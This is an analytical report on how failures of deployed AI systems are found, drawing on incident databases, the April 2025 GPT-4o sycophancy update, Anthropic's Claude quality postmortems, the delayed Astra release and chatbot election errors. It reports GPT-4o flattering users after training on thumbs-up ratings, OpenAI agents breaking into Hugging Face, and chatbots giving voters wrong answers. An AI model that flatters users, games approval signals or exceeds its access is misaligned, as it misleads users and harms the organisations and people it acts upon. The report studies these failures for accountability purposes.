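The figures of 6.3% for AI devices and one-third for drugs don't show that AI devices are safer. The drug figure includes new warnings, while the device figure counts only recalls, and many of the AI devices had been on the market for just a few years. Doctors also have long-established ways to report suspected side effects of drugs, whereas a radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it may never find out.

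### Incident databases and companies' records

The AI Incident Database collects publicly reported harms from AI systems. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) covers 480 of its incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams and other deliberate misuse. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest.

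The 5% figure certainly underestimates how often companies find their own failures, because the database depends largely on news coverage, which misses failures that companies find and fix quietly. The researchers acknowledge this bias. The figure is better evidence about the failures the public hears of, and people outside the company were the first to find nearly all of those.

Their most striking result is much weaker. They coded 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly meeting the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others, and they infer that internal monitoring may improve compliance. But they based this coding partly on how each incident came to light, so an incident that monitoring detected would count as evidence of monitoring almost by definition.

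News reports also rarely explain what went wrong technically, a common criticism of the database that *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reviews. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether a better test would have found the fault. Any one company may also see only part of the evidence. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the signs of an incident can be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and developers who build on somebody else's model. If the CV company's licensed model starts to misread dates, each employer might see a few odd rankings, and the laboratory might see none.

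Companies' internal records avoid some of the bias in news coverage. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automated monitors found the rest. "People" includes the provider's own engineers as well as customers, so these figures don't show how many incidents outsiders found. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so some of these failures were probably found before wide use. The researchers attribute the higher share of human reports partly to the immaturity of the services and to the use of monitors adapted from other kinds of software.

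Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of them, the system passed all its health checks while giving wrong output. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to notice, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a scheduled job changed the model that indexes a company's documents without changing the one that reads the queries. The system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

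The true average must be longer than 4.2 days, because the researchers included only incidents with a documented cause, which excludes failures nobody has noticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a similar share, with no alert in 19 of 36 public incidents. That sample is small and includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which most people wouldn't call AI. Both samples contain only failures that somebody eventually found, so silent failures are probably more common than either share suggests.

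### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies' own accounts are more useful for seeing why a failure reached users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each check had shown.

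OpenAI's update did well on fixed tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good test and trial results and released the update.

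Those figures were less independent than they seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also uses those ratings to judge trials with real users. A model trained to get thumbs-up is likely to do well in such a trial, whether or not its answers help people. The CV company would make the same mistake if it trained its system on recruiters' clicks and then judged the new version by clicks.

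The release went from its first users to everybody in about a day. OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI didn't publish how many people were affected, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives 500 million weekly users for ChatGPT, so well over a hundred million people had probably used the update by then.

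Monitoring found the problem quickly, but the update had already been rolled out. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression, and to add tests for flattery. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

### Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026

In August and early September 2025, three faults made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the first to 5 August, when the company's systems began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The other two faults came from releases on 25 and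 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes removed the most probable next word from a model's options.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and released them to small groups first, but neither step revealed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the benchmark scores hardly moved. A small first group would have been unlikely to reveal the routing fault. About eight of every 1,000 requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and the answers would have been only somewhat worse than usual, so d in the formula for staged rollout was close to zero.

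Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and withdrew the last of the other changes on 12 September. That same day it announced in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes, and it published the full explanation within a week.

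Around 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server because of the routing fault. Anthropic caught the fault before wide use if that means before it affected most users, but not if it means before most users were on the faulty service, because everybody had been using it for a month.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. Seven months later it had to explain another decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three overlapping changes:

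- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code reason less by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later step, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

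The bug that cleared the reasoning had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Employees missed it because many of them had a different version from the public one, and because two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. A company that relies on its staff as the first stage of a rollout should give them the same version that customers will get. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

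Of the other two changes, one reduced Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's tests had shown before release that this made Claude slightly worse, and the company accepted this in return for speed, but many users disagreed with that choice. The other change was an instruction to be brief. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of tests, run during the investigation, showed a drop of 3% on one of them. Anthropic could have run the broader set before release, so testing could have caught this problem. Anthropic credits users' reports with helping it find and fix all three problems.

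None of these faults would count as a serious incident under the AI Act. They are well documented partly because users had already noticed them and the company had to explain them. A fault of the same size that made Claude slightly worse at, say, Portuguese legal questions might have left no public record.

### The delay of Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that after internal tests it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company extended its safety tests before release and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

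OpenAI had also paused some of its training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions until it had set new security requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September it said that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By the time it released the model on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this level as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

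This is the clearest public example of tests changing a major release, but it is hard to count as a caught failure. The tests found a dangerous ability in a model that was working as well as OpenAI had hoped, or better. Nobody can know what would have happened if Astra had come out in early August with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may also have been unusually cautious because the Hugging Face incident, a failure it hadn't caught, had just shown how much damage such abilities can do.

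OpenAI had an uncertain warning about both Astra and GPT-4o. The warning about Astra concerned a level that OpenAI had already defined in its safety framework. For GPT-4o, the company had no measure of flattery and no rule for what to do if a tester felt uneasy. The stakes were higher with Astra, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company can act on a doubt much more easily if it has written down in advance what it will do when it can't rule out a problem.

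### Wrong answers about voting

Outsiders have repeatedly found that chatbots already used by hundreds of millions of people give wrong answers about elections. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported on wrong answers about voting. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a Forum AI study of four chatbots, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

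In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put 15 questions that voters might ask, such as how to register or vote by post, to six models for each of ten US states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They asked in English and in Spanish, and checked the responses against full answers they had already prepared from official sources. In English, 12% of the responses were wrong or out of date, and another 16% left out something a voter would need. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, 18% were wrong or out of date, and 55% were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English.

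These rates probably overstate how often an average voter gets a wrong answer. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, and asked each question only once. They also reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public apps have. The differences between models are more informative, because they show that better results were possible with the technology of the time. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete English answers 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers reached in the same way. Muse Spark scored 61%, but the researchers had to collect its answers by hand and advise against comparing it directly with the other models.

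For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* in *The Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots shortly before the November election, using addresses in every US county. In more than 3,000 voter guides, the chatbots often made mistakes, and 48% of the time they failed to say which congressional district an address was in. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for partners to supply reliable election information, but that didn't prevent the errors. Some of the errors came from websites that seemed to contain AI-written mistakes.

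States United's *AI and Elections* found that chatbots' answers had become more accurate, but were often still incomplete and sent voters to their state's official website less than half the time. The studies used different questions and standards, so comparing their error rates can't establish how fast the chatbots are improving.

De la Fuente and colleagues needed only 150 questions, the official answers and seven analysts to find these errors. Such a test doesn't require access to a model's internals, and a large developer could run it before each release and again whenever a state changes its rules. By 2026 the companies had known about the problem for more than two years, so their main failure was doing too little about it.

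### Failures of detection and failures to act

The table shows when each failure first became visible to anybody, when the company first acted on it, and when it became public. "In wide use" means after the faulty version had reached most users.

| Case | First visible | First acted on | First public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Before release, to some expert testers | In wide use, 27 April 2025 | In wide use, within days |
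| Claude's routing fault | In wide use, through complaints in early August 2025 | In wide use, late August; fixed 4 September | In wide use, August, through users' reports |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Before release, as a small drop in tests | In wide use; reversed 7 April 2026 | In wide use, soon after 4 March |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | In wide use, through complaints after 26 March 2026 | In wide use; fixed 10 April | In wide use, through users' reports |
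| Instruction to be brief in Claude Code | In wide use, in a broader test | In wide use; withdrawn 20 April 2026 | In wide use, by 23 April |
| Astra's hacking abilities | Before release, in internal tests | Before release, by 7 August 2026 | Before release, 7 August |
| Wrong answers about voting | In wide use, by February 2024 | In wide use, with partial success | In wide use, by February 2024 |

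The routing fault and the lost reasoning were mainly failures of detection. Anthropic received complaints but had no good way to distinguish them from the usual ones, and its tests measured the wrong things. It would have helped to use more sensitive tests and to compare complaints with the dates of recent changes.

In the GPT-4o and voting-answer cases, someone had seen the problem, but the company responsible did too little about it. A rule about who can stop a release, and on what evidence, would have helped more than another test. The reduced reasoning in Claude Code is closer to these two cases, except that Anthropic deliberately made a tradeoff that many customers disliked.

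Hindsight makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Testers may well say that something feels off before many releases that turn out fine, and companies have no reason to publish those cases. If nine in ten such warnings are false, blocking every release that draws one would be expensive. To measure how often warnings are false, a company would have to record each one before launch, along with its decision and the outcome. These records would also provide much of the data missing from the catch rate.

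A company can also respond to an uncertain warning by releasing more slowly. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. If it had limited the update to 1% of its 500 million weekly users for those two days, at most about five million people would have been exposed. But OpenAI would have caught the problem at that stage only if it had also examined those users' conversations with the model, since the ratings from its first small trial had been good.
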